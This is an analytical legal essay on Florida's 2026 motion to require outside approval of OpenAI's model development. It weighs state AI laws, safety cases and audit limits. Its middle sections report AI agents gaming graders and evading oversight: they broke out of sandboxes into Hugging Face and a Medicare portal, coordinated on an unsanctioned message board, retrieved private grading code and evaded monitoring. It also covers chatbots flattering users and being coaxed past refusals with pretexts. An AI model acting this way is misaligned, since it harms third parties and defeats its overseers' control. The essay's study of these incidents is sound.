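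New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have made the initial judgment of that risk themselves, without needing anyone's approval. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law more closely, and the amendments dropped the ban.

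Neither law provides for approval before a model is developed, or even before it is released. Both rely on disclosure and on penalties for companies that fail to report or to follow their own rules. Florida is asking a judge for something that the California and New York legislatures considered only in weaker forms and then left out. The laws could still help the judge in a smaller way, because a reviewer could check whether OpenAI keeps the promises in its published framework.

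### How OpenAI approves its own models

OpenAI already has an approval process. Its "Managing frontier AI risk" describes a review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways.

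A safety case for an agent might claim that the agent cannot reach the internet during training. OpenAI would support this claim with a description of the network, the results of attempts to break out, and evidence that staff can stop the run in time. This is more useful to a reviewer than a list of test scores because it shows which assumptions each part of the argument depends on.

The process differs from Florida's request mainly in that OpenAI itself decides whether the case its staff write is good enough. Pusateri defended this general approach in the statement to Axios, saying that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". The approach has merit because OpenAI's engineers know far more about their models than any outsider does. But they also work for a company that earns money by releasing models, and OpenAI reported 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October.

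The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which is outside the company's management, can demand changes to a model or halt its release. OpenAI agreed to this with Delaware's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. The committee is not a third party, because its members are directors of OpenAI's foundation, which is a defendant in Florida's suit. It is still a useful precedent, because a state attorney general secured the arrangement by negotiation, without asking a judge to design it.

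A court could add an outside reviewer to OpenAI's existing reviews more easily than it could create a new system. The outsider would read the same safety case as OpenAI's reviewers and would have to agree before the model moved to the next stage. This would work for staff use and release but would not cover the start of training, because the first of these reviews comes when a model leaves research. If the development clause covers training, OpenAI would also need a review before training begins.

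### Whether an outsider can certify a model as safe

Even a competent, independent reviewer with full access could not show that a frontier model is safe in general, partly because testing cannot rule out rare failures. If an agent completes 3,000 independent tasks typical of real use and never misbehaves, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that its true rate of misbehavior is below 1 in 1,000. (At a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean results is 0.999^3000, or about 5%.) An agent that performs a million tasks a day could still misbehave up to 1,000 times a day. To lower the limit to 1 in a million, the reviewer would need about 3 million clean tests.

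The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is increasingly doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in them. OpenAI's own findings on GPT-6.2 Astra support this conclusion. Reviewers can make tests more realistic or examine a model's internal activity, but neither method is dependable enough to support a guarantee.

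Researchers who favor outside audits accept much of this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from a limited check of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. They recommended starting with the lower levels because the methods for the highest do not yet exist. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions, because a model can pass every test and still cause harm if staff ignore a warning or give it the wrong permissions.

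Florida's request, at least as reporters quote it, is more achievable because the third party would approve the guardrails and would not have to certify the model. An outsider could try to reach the internet from inside a training environment, or order a halt without warning and time whether the model's output stops within the 35 seconds OpenAI describes. Those tests have clear results that a judge could understand. Approving the guardrails on a finished chatbot is much harder, because the reviewer has to predict what millions of people will type into it. A judge who wanted a workable order could therefore require specific, testable controls on training, and for release require only that an outsider report what it tested and what it found.

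## The agent incidents and OpenAI's own warnings as evidence

Florida's allegations about ChatGPT and teenagers can support limits on the chatbot, but they hardly explain why a court should control the development of unreleased models. To justify the development clause, the state relies on what OpenAI's agents did over the summer and on what OpenAI and Altman have said about AI's dangers.

Much of the evidence about the agents comes from OpenAI. According to Walker and Lotz, the state's lawyers describe several incidents in which OpenAI says its models got around safety restraints while completing tasks. That helps Florida, because the company can hardly dispute what it has published. Florida's evidence code also generally lets a party use its opponent's statements, even where it would exclude the same words from someone else as hearsay. But if incident reports help a state shut down a company's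 research, other companies will have a reason to publish less.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. In Sutton's summary of the state's account, AI systems "broke free of their programmed constraints" and hacked into third-party servers. METR (August 2026) investigated independently and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 agents joined the attack.

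Those numbers support the state's basic claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents. They are weaker evidence of how often an agent misbehaves, because the agents were sharing information. A few may have found a way in and the rest followed, in which case the 700 participants would be closer to one failure that spread than to 700 separate failures. That would still be bad for OpenAI, because it runs very large numbers of agents at once.

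METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, rather than to steal the answers or to escape for its own sake. This fits less well with the state's account. Ordinary training could plausibly produce this behavior, because developers reward a model for high scores and the model can learn to look for whatever determines them. OpenAI could fairly say that "broke free" makes the episode sound like a rebellion.

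That argument would not help OpenAI much. Hugging Face suffered the same break-in regardless of the agents' motive, and future agents may well have the same motive because developers score their models in nearly every training run and test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", which Florida can quote as an acknowledgment that worse could follow.

In a related episode on 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change the settings of an evaluation and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "AI #195" (November 2026). Press reports do not list this among the incidents in the motion. It would still be useful to the state because it happened entirely inside the company, and no rule about ChatGPT's customers could have prevented it.

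METR examined the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, so its report is better evidence of how OpenAI lost control than of the harm to Hugging Face. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the same break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards". This is also an allegation, and it adds nothing to Florida's proof unless California's investigators find new facts.

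### RubyGems, US government websites and Australia's Medicare portal

The public evidence on the other three incidents is thinner. Stan reports that the motion includes an attack on RubyGems, which distributes shared code packages for the Ruby programming language. Such services are sensitive targets because companies often install packages from them automatically, so one altered package can end up in many programs. But "attack" can mean anything from a failed attempt to a serious compromise, and Stan gives no date and describes no damage. Florida would have to show the judge how serious the attack was.

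Reporters differ on whether the agents got into government websites. Stan describes attempted hacks of US government sites, as do Walker and Lotz, while Sutton writes that OpenAI's systems "infiltrated government websites". Both accounts could be right, since the Australian portal was also a government website. Most likely, the agents got into the Australian site but failed to get into the American ones.

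If so, the American incidents probably did little or no direct harm. They would still be some evidence about how well OpenAI controls its agents, because an agent that tries to enter a government system and fails has already ignored its limits, and the website's defenses may have stopped it rather than OpenAI's.

More is public about the Australian case. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" by Information Age (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Stan describes the site as a portal for Medicare statistics. Such portals normally hold totals rather than individual records, which would fit the prime minister's view of the effects. Walker and Lotz refer less specifically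 to an Australian health department site, which could suggest that the agent reached patients' files.

The three-month delay may be more useful to Florida than the breach. Either OpenAI knew in June and did not tell the foreign government, or its monitoring missed an agent entering that government's system. Sutton reports that the state says some of the intrusions happened without OpenAI's knowledge, so the state's lawyers seem to favor the second explanation, at least for some incidents. Either explanation is a reason for more outside scrutiny, but neither leads directly to a ban on development. A duty to report incidents quickly would address the first problem, and better monitoring of existing agents would address the second.

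Only one of the four incidents, the Hugging Face break-in, clearly happened during testing. The coverage of the motion does not establish whether the agents in the other three were being trained, tested or used by customers. If customers were using released agents, the obvious remedy would be to restrict those agents, and there would be little evidence for controlling development beyond one very serious case. The reports also mention no victim in Florida and no physical injury.

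### The tens of thousands of other incidents

Florida's lawyers also rely on a much larger number, the tens of thousands of incidents in Madison Mills's Axios report of 26 September. Walker and Lotz, also of Axios, write that these included models getting past guardrails, setting up message boards, hijacking websites, trying to avoid monitoring, giving themselves instructions (self-prompting) and breaking out of sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software safely.

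Before that, the public had known of only dozens of incidents. As of mid-October, OpenAI had published just 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (October 2026). A judge could reasonably conclude that the four incidents described above are a small sample of a larger problem.

It is hard to say how much larger. Walker and Lotz add that the incidents vary in severity, and that investigators know of no real-world harm from most of those they have examined so far. Hijacking a website can hurt someone directly, while self-prompting may be harmless or even intended by the developer. A combined total shows how much there is to investigate, but doesn't measure how dangerous the models are.

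What counts as one incident also matters. If investigators counted each agent separately, the message board that METR examined would account for about 1,200 incidents, and 17 episodes of that size would bring the total above 20,000. A total in the tens of thousands would be far more alarming if they counted each episode once. The total would also be more informative if Florida could compare it with the number of tasks the agents carried out. Twenty thousand incidents would be a rate of one in a thousand if the agents carried out 20 million tasks, but one in a million if they carried out 20 billion.

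The caveat about harm does not clear OpenAI, however. It covers only the incidents that investigators have examined, and "most" means that some may have done real damage. The Medicare case also shows that months can pass before a victim learns of a breach, so harm unknown in September may come to light by the following spring.

A bigger problem for Florida is that the investigations also involve Anthropic. If both companies' models misbehave in these ways, the count is good evidence that the industry has trouble controlling its agents but weaker evidence that OpenAI is unusually careless. Florida does not have to prove that OpenAI is worse than its competitors, but Anthropic's involvement makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that an order against it alone would miss much of the danger.

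The Axios report is also secondhand. To rely on the count, Florida would need the companies' own records or a witness who had worked with them. OpenAI holds many of those records, and the state could request them in the lawsuit. Limiting the request to incidents that affected outside systems or got past OpenAI's monitoring would probably give the judge more useful evidence than the full total.

### OpenAI's two pauses

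Twice in the six weeks before the motion, OpenAI announced that it was stopping some of its work. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios (August 2026) reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, software scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Much of an agent's skill at long tasks comes from this training, and the interest in scoring that METR found quite possibly does too.

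In the second, broader pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. Walker and Lotz reported that its conditions for resuming included "alignment improvements" as well as more safeguards. (Alignment is the work of getting a model to do what its developers intend.) Uthmeier filed the motion more than halfway through this pause.

The pauses help Florida because OpenAI would find it difficult to argue that halting development is impossible, or that no responsible company would do it, when it had just done so itself. The second pause also suggests that the August measures had not solved the whole problem. That inference is limited, because the August pause concerned some reinforcement learning, and the model that got internet access in September may have exposed a different weakness.

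OpenAI can argue the opposite. Its staff found a problem, stopped work inside the company and changed their controls without a court order. A judge might see that as evidence that OpenAI's own safeguards work. Florida would reply that the company chose when to stop, what to fix and when to start again, and could choose differently next time if a competitor were about to release a better model. How much a voluntary pause weakens the case for an injunction is a legal question, but the pause does show that OpenAI can stop and sometimes thinks it should.

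The pauses were short, one for two weeks and the other 11 days, which weakens the comparison with Florida's request. A company may easily absorb such pauses when it controls the restart date, but could still lose most of its customers and researchers under an order that lasts until a lawsuit ends.

### The argument about the mast

The state claims that OpenAI has already agreed with it. According to Stan, the state's lawyers call their request "rare" because OpenAI and Altman have publicly supported it themselves. The lawyers then refer to the defendants asking the government to tie them to the mast. Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, reported that Uthmeier similarly claimed OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology.

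The comparison with Ulysses is apt. In the *Odyssey*, he gives his orders before he hears the Sirens, and he tells his men to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. Florida can therefore argue that OpenAI's objections today are to be expected, and that the court should listen to what the company said when it was thinking more calmly.

Press reports do not make clear which statements the state's lawyers cite. Uthmeier's remark about Altman "slowing down" suggests at least one recent statement. Altman's earlier record also contains plenty that Florida could use:

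- In "Machine intelligence, part 2", a 2015 blog post, Altman wrote that the US and all other governments should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence.
- In "Planning for AGI and beyond" (February 2023), Altman wrote for OpenAI that at some point it may be "important to get independent review before starting to train future systems".
- On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also called for safety standards and independent audits.
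- Later that month, in "Governance of superintelligence", Altman and his fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority that could inspect the most advanced systems and require audits.

The February 2023 statement is the closest to the development clause because it concerns training rather than release and describes review by someone outside the company. Florida could cite it if a judge thought review before training was an eccentric idea. But Altman wrote only that such review "may be important" at "some point", and did not ask for it immediately.

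Altman was more definite in his Senate testimony. He wanted a government agency with the power to forbid work on powerful models, and independent experts to check whether those models met the agency's standards. The same rules would apply to every developer above a threshold. The reported version of Florida's clause has no threshold, no agency and no standards. "Governance of superintelligence" also supports a threshold, saying that companies should be able to develop models below a significant level of capability without licenses or audits.

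At a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, however, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a heavy-handed process of prior government approval for AI, and Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". OpenAI's lawyers would surely quote that answer. Florida might respond that Altman was talking about government approval, while the motion asks for approval by a third party, or that the events of 2026 changed his mind. A later statement about slowing down would support the second response. Even so, the 2025 answer makes it hard to argue that OpenAI has consistently endorsed anything like this order.

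The statements also do not amount to an admission that OpenAI cannot regulate its own technology. The company has admitted particular failures, and its leaders have said that companies should not govern powerful AI by themselves. Someone can believe both and still think that their own company's controls are good enough for the model it is currently training. Florida therefore has to rely on the incidents to show that the controls are inadequate.

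### The warnings of human extinction

Ars Technica's report on the motion, which Slashdot reposted, put fears of extinction at the center of Florida's case for halting development. This is an unusual strategy for a consumer protection suit. Florida argues that OpenAI's leaders are still building advanced AI after saying it could kill everyone, and that their agents have already escaped their controls. The state considers the risk unacceptable and wants outside checks before OpenAI develops the technology further.

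Altman has given such warnings. In "Machine intelligence, part 1", another blog post from 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, which said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

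These warnings are good evidence that Altman knew of the danger, or at least believed in it, but poor evidence of how large it is. The 2023 statement doesn't give a probability or a date, or mention any particular model. Altman's opinion deserves some weight because he knows the technology well, but a judge would want to hear from researchers who can explain how a model OpenAI is likely to train during the lawsuit might cause a catastrophe.

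The incidents provide part of the missing link by showing that present-day agents can defeat controls their developers trusted, cooperate in large numbers and reach computers they were never meant to access. If much more capable agents did the same, the consequences could be far worse. Killing people on a vast scale would still go far beyond trying to find out how a test works, and informed researchers disagree about how likely agents are to do it. The incidents make the extinction argument harder to dismiss, but they do not show that OpenAI's next model would pose that danger.

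Florida could reply that it need not show a high probability of harm when the possible loss is so great. A 1% chance of killing everyone would be intolerable by the standards of almost any other industry. That reasoning is sensible for policy, but courts generally require proof that harm is likely before they grant an injunction. A judge may also be reluctant to accept an argument that would apply equally to any technology with a small and disputed chance of disaster.

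An order against one company could be worthwhile even if other companies kept developing advanced AI. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies were each developing it and each had an independent 1% chance of causing extinction. The combined risk would be about 4.9%. Stopping one company would reduce it to about 3.9% if the other four carried on as before. The reduction would be smaller if they hired its researchers and won its customers. A cut of one percentage point in the risk of human extinction would be enormously valuable, but the remaining risk shows why people who worry most about extinction usually ask for rules that cover every developer.

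Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed the 2023 statement. If signing it and then continuing to build AI is reckless, Florida could make the same accusation against their companies.

### Whether asking for regulation amounts to consent

In OpenAI's short public answer to the motion, Pusateri asked for policies that cover the whole industry. He did not deny the incidents. He offered to work with states, thereby accepting that they have some part in making the rules, but he did not agree that a state judge should make them for OpenAI alone.

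His distinction has a real basis. A company may, without hypocrisy, want every developer to slow down and still prefer racing ahead to being the only one that stops. A fishing company can support a catch limit for every boat in a bay because the fish are running out, and still object if a judge ties up only its own boats, since its rivals would keep depleting the fish and the company would go bankrupt.

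The story of Ulysses helps OpenAI's case. His precautions covered everyone aboard, because he had his sailors' ears stopped with wax so that they couldn't steer toward the Sirens. Florida's request would restrict only OpenAI, while several other companies facing the same temptation could keep developing new models.

Florida still has a decent answer. OpenAI's leaders did not say that the risk would become acceptable if Congress failed to act. A state attorney general cannot pass an industry-wide law, but he can start by suing a company whose agents have broken into other people's computers. OpenAI has also twice paused work on its own, without any reported agreement that its competitors would stop too, so it does not always wait for them. The pauses were brief, so they show only that the company will accept some disadvantage for the sake of safety.

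The earlier statements are not legal consent to an injunction. Companies often consent to injunctions to settle cases, but they agree to particular terms that both sides put before a judge. Altman could not have agreed in 2023 to an order that Florida drafted in 2026. His speeches and testimony also do not prevent OpenAI from opposing the motion. Courts sometimes hold parties to positions they took in earlier legal proceedings, especially if they won by taking them, but that rule does not normally extend to policy advice given to Congress or published on a company's website.

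By challenging Altman to join the request, Uthmeier implicitly concedes that Altman has not already consented to it. If Altman did join, the judge might be able to enter an agreed order quickly. As long as OpenAI opposes the motion, Florida has to prove its case.

The statements can still be useful as evidence. OpenAI suggested outside review of training in 2023, so it would have trouble calling the idea absurd now. It would also have trouble claiming that nobody could have foreseen agents causing serious harm. A judge could give the statements weight on both points and still reject the claim that the defendants endorsed this order. The motion would probably be more persuasive if it said less about the mast metaphor and more about the Hugging Face incident, for which the state has an independent investigation, a date and an outside victim.

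## Whether the state's legal claims reach model development

The agent incidents can justify an injunction only if they support a legal claim in the lawsuit. Florida's claims all concern ChatGPT, which people in Florida already use, while the development clause covers models that OpenAI has not finished building. The claims could plausibly support conditions on putting a new model into ChatGPT, but they are a much weaker basis for controlling how OpenAI trains one.

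### The ten counts

Four of the ten counts in the June complaint fall under FDUTPA, which forbids unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices in "any trade or commerce". The other six come mostly from judge-made common law. Florida brings the fraud count against OpenAI alone and the other nine against both OpenAI and Altman. The table combines the tests that the Florida Attorney General cites with the usual elements of the common law claims.

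| Count | What Florida must prove | What the count asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair practices (FDUTPA) | The practice offends established public policy and is immoral, oppressive or substantially harmful to consumers | Injunction, damages, penalties |
| Unconscionable practices (FDUTPA) | Consumers had no meaningful choice, and the terms unreasonably favored OpenAI | Injunction, damages, penalties |
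| Deceptive practices (FDUTPA) | A statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment | Injunction, damages, penalties |
| Unfair collection of children's data (FDUTPA) | OpenAI broke the rules under COPPA | Injunction, damages, penalties |
| Negligence | OpenAI owed a duty of care, breached it and caused harm | Damages |
| Gross negligence | OpenAI consciously disregarded a clear and present danger | Damages |
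| Design defect | ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | Damages |
| Failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of risks it knew or should have known about | Damages |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI knowingly made a false and important statement, and people relied on it and suffered harm | Damages |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct annoys the community or harms public health | Injunction, money |

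The negligence and design defect counts deal most directly with how OpenAI builds its models, but Florida seeks only money under them. To get an injunction, the state has to rely on FDUTPA or nuisance law.

FDUTPA makes part of the state's case easier, because Florida does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular person believed a false claim. Unfairness is harder to show, because the state's lawyers also cite a test that requires substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers and competition. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, and OpenAI will presumably argue that most of them find it useful and come to no harm.

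The unconscionability and fraud counts look weak. Unconscionability usually concerns one-sided contracts, and OpenAI's take-it-or-leave-it terms resemble those of nearly every online service. In the fraud count, Florida alleges that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but fraud normally requires more than carelessness about the truth.

Nuisance law is broader, but a Florida appeals court has refused to use it to redesign a product. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), Miami-Dade County sued gun manufacturers and sought an injunction to make them change their guns. The court called this an attempt to regulate firearms through the judiciary. It also reasoned that once the manufacturers had sold the guns, they did not control what people did with them. Florida can distinguish that case to some extent, because OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and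 can change ChatGPT's answers at any time. That control is a good reason to let a judge regulate how ChatGPT operates, but it adds little to the case for regulating training.

### A federal privacy law inside a state claim

Florida brings its COPPA allegations under FDUTPA, which treats a violation of any law against unfair or deceptive practices as a violation of FDUTPA itself. The state can therefore prove that OpenAI broke the federal rules while bringing only a state claim. The Florida Attorney General expressly disclaims any federal cause of action, which helped the state win the September remand.

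Florida still has to prove that OpenAI violated COPPA. The law covers services directed to children, and other services only when the operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's personal information. ChatGPT is a general service, so the case will probably depend on what OpenAI knew. Florida points to widespread reporting about children's use of chatbots, including a study in which 9% of children aged eight and nine used them. This could show OpenAI knew that some users must be under 13, but not that it knew a particular user was. The state also alleges that children enter false birth dates, which would help explain why OpenAI did not know. Internal records would be much better evidence, particularly if OpenAI's software had flagged accounts as belonging to young children.

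This count has the clearest connection to model training, because by default OpenAI can use people's chats to improve its models. If OpenAI had collected children's chats unlawfully, a judge could reasonably forbid it to train on them. One precedent is a 2022 federal settlement in which the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy any algorithms it had built with children's data collected in violation of COPPA. An order like that would restrict development in a way that matches the violation, and OpenAI could comply by leaving the data out, without a third party's approval.

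### Why Florida is suing Altman personally

Under FDUTPA, Florida courts have held individuals liable for deceptive practices they took part in or had authority to control. A chief executive is not automatically liable for what the company does, so the Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production.

The most specific allegation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that Google was about to release a model and moved its own launch to the day before. The complaint alleges that OpenAI then tested GPT-4o for one week instead of the months required, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If Florida can prove this, it has a good argument that Altman took part directly.

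Much of the remaining material about Altman is less useful. Florida's lawyers devote pages to his conduct at earlier companies, relying heavily on a *New Yorker* article from April 2026. A judge is unlikely to give much weight to anonymous colleagues quoted in a magazine, and a party generally cannot use someone's past lies to prove that he lied this time. Sworn testimony from former OpenAI directors would carry more weight, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company has already produced some.

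Altman has a separate defense because he lives in California. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), the Florida Supreme Court held that a woman attacked at a Florida convenience store could not sue the chain's Texas-based chief executive in Florida over decisions he had made only in his corporate role. The court left open the possibility of such suits in cases of fraud or other intentional misconduct. Florida alleges that Altman acted willfully, but it did not include him in the fraud count, which would have been the most obvious way to use that exception.

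Dismissing Altman from the case would do little to weaken the development clause, because an injunction against a company normally also binds its officers once they know about it. Naming him would matter more if he left OpenAI and developed models elsewhere.

### What Florida says ChatGPT did

The most serious allegation with a clear connection to the state concerns the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT how many victims would bring national attention and when the student union was busiest. The chatbot answered and, shortly before he started firing, also explained how his handgun worked. Florida also cites the 2026 killing of two University of South Florida graduate students, in which it says the suspect asked ChatGPT about disposing of bodies.

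Most of the other deaths in the complaint happened outside Florida. One was the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI in California. Florida repeats the family's allegations that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and wrote a suicide note for him. These accounts are more specific than general complaints about AI because they quote actual conversations, but they come largely from other people's lawsuits. Florida would need the full chat logs to show what ChatGPT wrote before and after the quoted lines.

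Florida also accuses OpenAI of making people dependent on ChatGPT through flattery, memory of past chats and expressions of feeling. It cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT answered "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the questions, since many people ask a chatbot questions whose correct answer is yes. A more informative four-week MIT Media Lab trial with nearly 1,000 participants found that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavier use.

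Florida objects to OpenAI's promotion of functions aimed at minors and to its parental controls. OpenAI introduced the controls in September 2025, but they work only after a parent and child link their accounts. Even then, parents receive alerts only in "limited situations" and cannot ask to see what their child has typed. In January 2026 OpenAI began introducing software that estimates whether a user is under 18, so the state goes too far when it says the company has no way of checking ages. Florida could still argue that the software makes too many mistakes.

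Five of the people in the complaint, including Raine, used GPT-4o. OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in February 2026, four months before Florida sued. This weakens the case that those harms will continue, though OpenAI could make a similar mistake with another model.

### Where the "no guardrails" remark comes from

The motion's quotation about minors and missing guardrails comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful online content. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said he had wanted to test ChatGPT's guardrails and that his reaction was, "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails." In June, the Florida Attorney General quoted him from a news report that PBS published in August 2025.

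The underlying study is the group's *Fake Friend*, from the same month. Researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When the chatbot refused, they could often get an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. They then sent each of 60 prompts to OpenAI's models 20 times, through the interface for software developers, and classified 53% of the 1,200 responses as harmful.

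That result supports Florida's claim that OpenAI oversold ChatGPT's safety for teenagers. But 47% of the responses were not harmful by the group's own standard, so "no guardrails" is an exaggeration. The 1,200 responses came from only 60 prompts, which the researchers wrote to bring out dangerous answers, so the study cannot show how often ordinary teenagers receive such advice. The developer interface may also lack protections that the ChatGPT app applies to a teenager's account.

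The researchers finished the study before OpenAI released GPT-5 or introduced parental controls. The study's age matters most for the development clause, because Florida used the remark in September 2026 to support an order about models that did not yet exist. Repeating the same 1,200 tests on ChatGPT's current model would cost little, and the judge would learn much more from the result than from a quotation from 2025.

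Some of the other research in the complaint concerns ChatGPT only partly or not at all. Florida says chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month "90% of the time". The psychiatrist Andrew Clark had presented each of ten chatbots with six harmful or unwise proposals, and nine of the ten supported that one. Overall, they endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32%. Florida does not give ChatGPT's individual results. The state also quotes a chatbot that encouraged a girl who was hearing voices to go into the woods, but that example comes from tests of other companies' companion apps.

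### How claims about ChatGPT could reach its next model

Florida's best argument starts from how OpenAI updates ChatGPT. The company regularly replaces the model behind the service, and users receive the new one without buying anything. A fault that arises in training can therefore reach millions of people on the day of release. For example, OpenAI admitted that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". If a judge could act only after such a release, some Floridians would already have been harmed.

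FDUTPA gives this argument some support. The attorney general can seek an injunction against someone who is "likely to violate" the act, as well as someone who already has. A judge may also impose "reasonable restrictions upon the future activities or investments of any defendant", to keep the defendant from engaging in the same type of endeavor. That provision is most obviously useful against people who would restart a scam under a new name, but its wording is broad enough for Florida to invoke it against OpenAI. It would be harder for Florida to show that a restriction on every new model is reasonable when the violation concerned ChatGPT.

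The state can also connect development to deception. In June it alleged that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as adequately tested and safety as central to its mission. For example, Florida's lawyers say OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI, then provided 1% to 2%. The agent incidents strengthen this argument because, if OpenAI cannot reliably control its agents, its assurances mislead consumers about something important.

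However, the usual remedy for a misleading statement is to stop making it or to correct it. Uthmeier's demand to "Stop calling it safe", which Stan quoted, fits that remedy. If OpenAI told every customer that it sometimes loses control of its agents, nobody could accuse it of hiding the problem, but it could still train models as before.

Unfairness is a better basis for the request. Florida already alleges that OpenAI offers "a dangerous product without adequate safety testing". If the judge agreed, it would make sense to require independent testing before OpenAI put another model into ChatGPT in Florida. But this reasoning supports a condition on release, not on development, because an untested model on OpenAI's own computers is not yet on offer to consumers. In the design defect count, the Florida Attorney General also ties the defect to release, alleging that ChatGPT is defective "when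 it leaves Defendants' control and is released directly to users in Florida".

OpenAI can also object on procedural grounds that the request goes beyond the state's complaint. In *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a preliminary injunction should provide the same kind of relief that a final judgment could. In June, Florida asked for temporary and permanent orders, but only against "the acts and practices complained of", which did not include training a future model without outside approval. *De Beers* concerned federal courts, but a Florida judge would probably find the principle sensible. The state could remove much of this objection by adding the agent incidents and a request for permanent controls on development to its complaint.

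### Break-ins that did not involve a sale

An amendment would still leave the problem of who was harmed, because no report identifies any of the organizations that OpenAI's agents attacked as a Florida customer of the company.

FDUTPA defines trade or commerce as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing a good, a service or another thing of value. OpenAI was arguably doing none of these when it ran the cybersecurity test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The same is arguably true of training a model that nobody outside the company can use. Florida could accurately call both activities preparation for a later sale, but that reasoning would bring nearly everything a company does in its laboratory under consumer law.

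Hugging Face's status as a company is a smaller obstacle, because FDUTPA's definition of a consumer includes businesses. A Florida appeals court also held in *Caribbean Cruise Line v. Better Business Bureau of Palm Beach County* (2015) that someone who is not a consumer can sue under the act, but must still prove harm to consumers. Florida would have to show that the break-in hurt people who used OpenAI's services, or that the same weakness threatens them.

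The incidents with the least public detail could help the state. If a paying customer's agent attacked RubyGems or a government website, OpenAI had provided that agent in the course of trade, and Florida customers might be using the same one. An agent that ignores its limits could damage its user's files or expose the user to a lawsuit. For its claims to cover training, the state would also have to show that the fault arises during training and that OpenAI cannot fix it before release.

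### FDUTPA's exemption for personal injury

The Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act does not apply to claims for personal injury, death, or damage to property other than the property in the consumer transaction. Florida's lawyers do not discuss this exemption in the complaint, although many of their strongest allegations involve deaths.

The exemption would probably prevent the state from using FDUTPA to recover damages for the shooting or the suicides. It is less likely to block an injunction, because Florida can argue that it is trying to stop an unfair practice rather than compensate anyone for an injury. OpenAI would answer that a claim about avoiding deaths is still, in substance, about personal injury. Florida has the stronger argument where it objects to false safety claims, because these can mislead a customer into paying for a subscription without causing any physical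 harm.

The exemption doesn't apply to the negligence and product liability counts because they don't depend on FDUTPA. That may be one reason the state included them, but it seeks only damages under those counts. Florida therefore cannot use the deaths to support the same injunction simply by relying on these counts instead.

The property part of the exemption creates a similar problem for the break-ins, because any damage to Hugging Face's servers was to property outside a consumer transaction. Florida could again answer that it is not seeking compensation for the damage, but it would still have to identify an unfair practice in trade or commerce.

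FDUTPA also exempts publishers and others who spread information on behalf of someone else without knowing that it violates the act. OpenAI would have trouble using that exemption, since its own model writes ChatGPT's answers.

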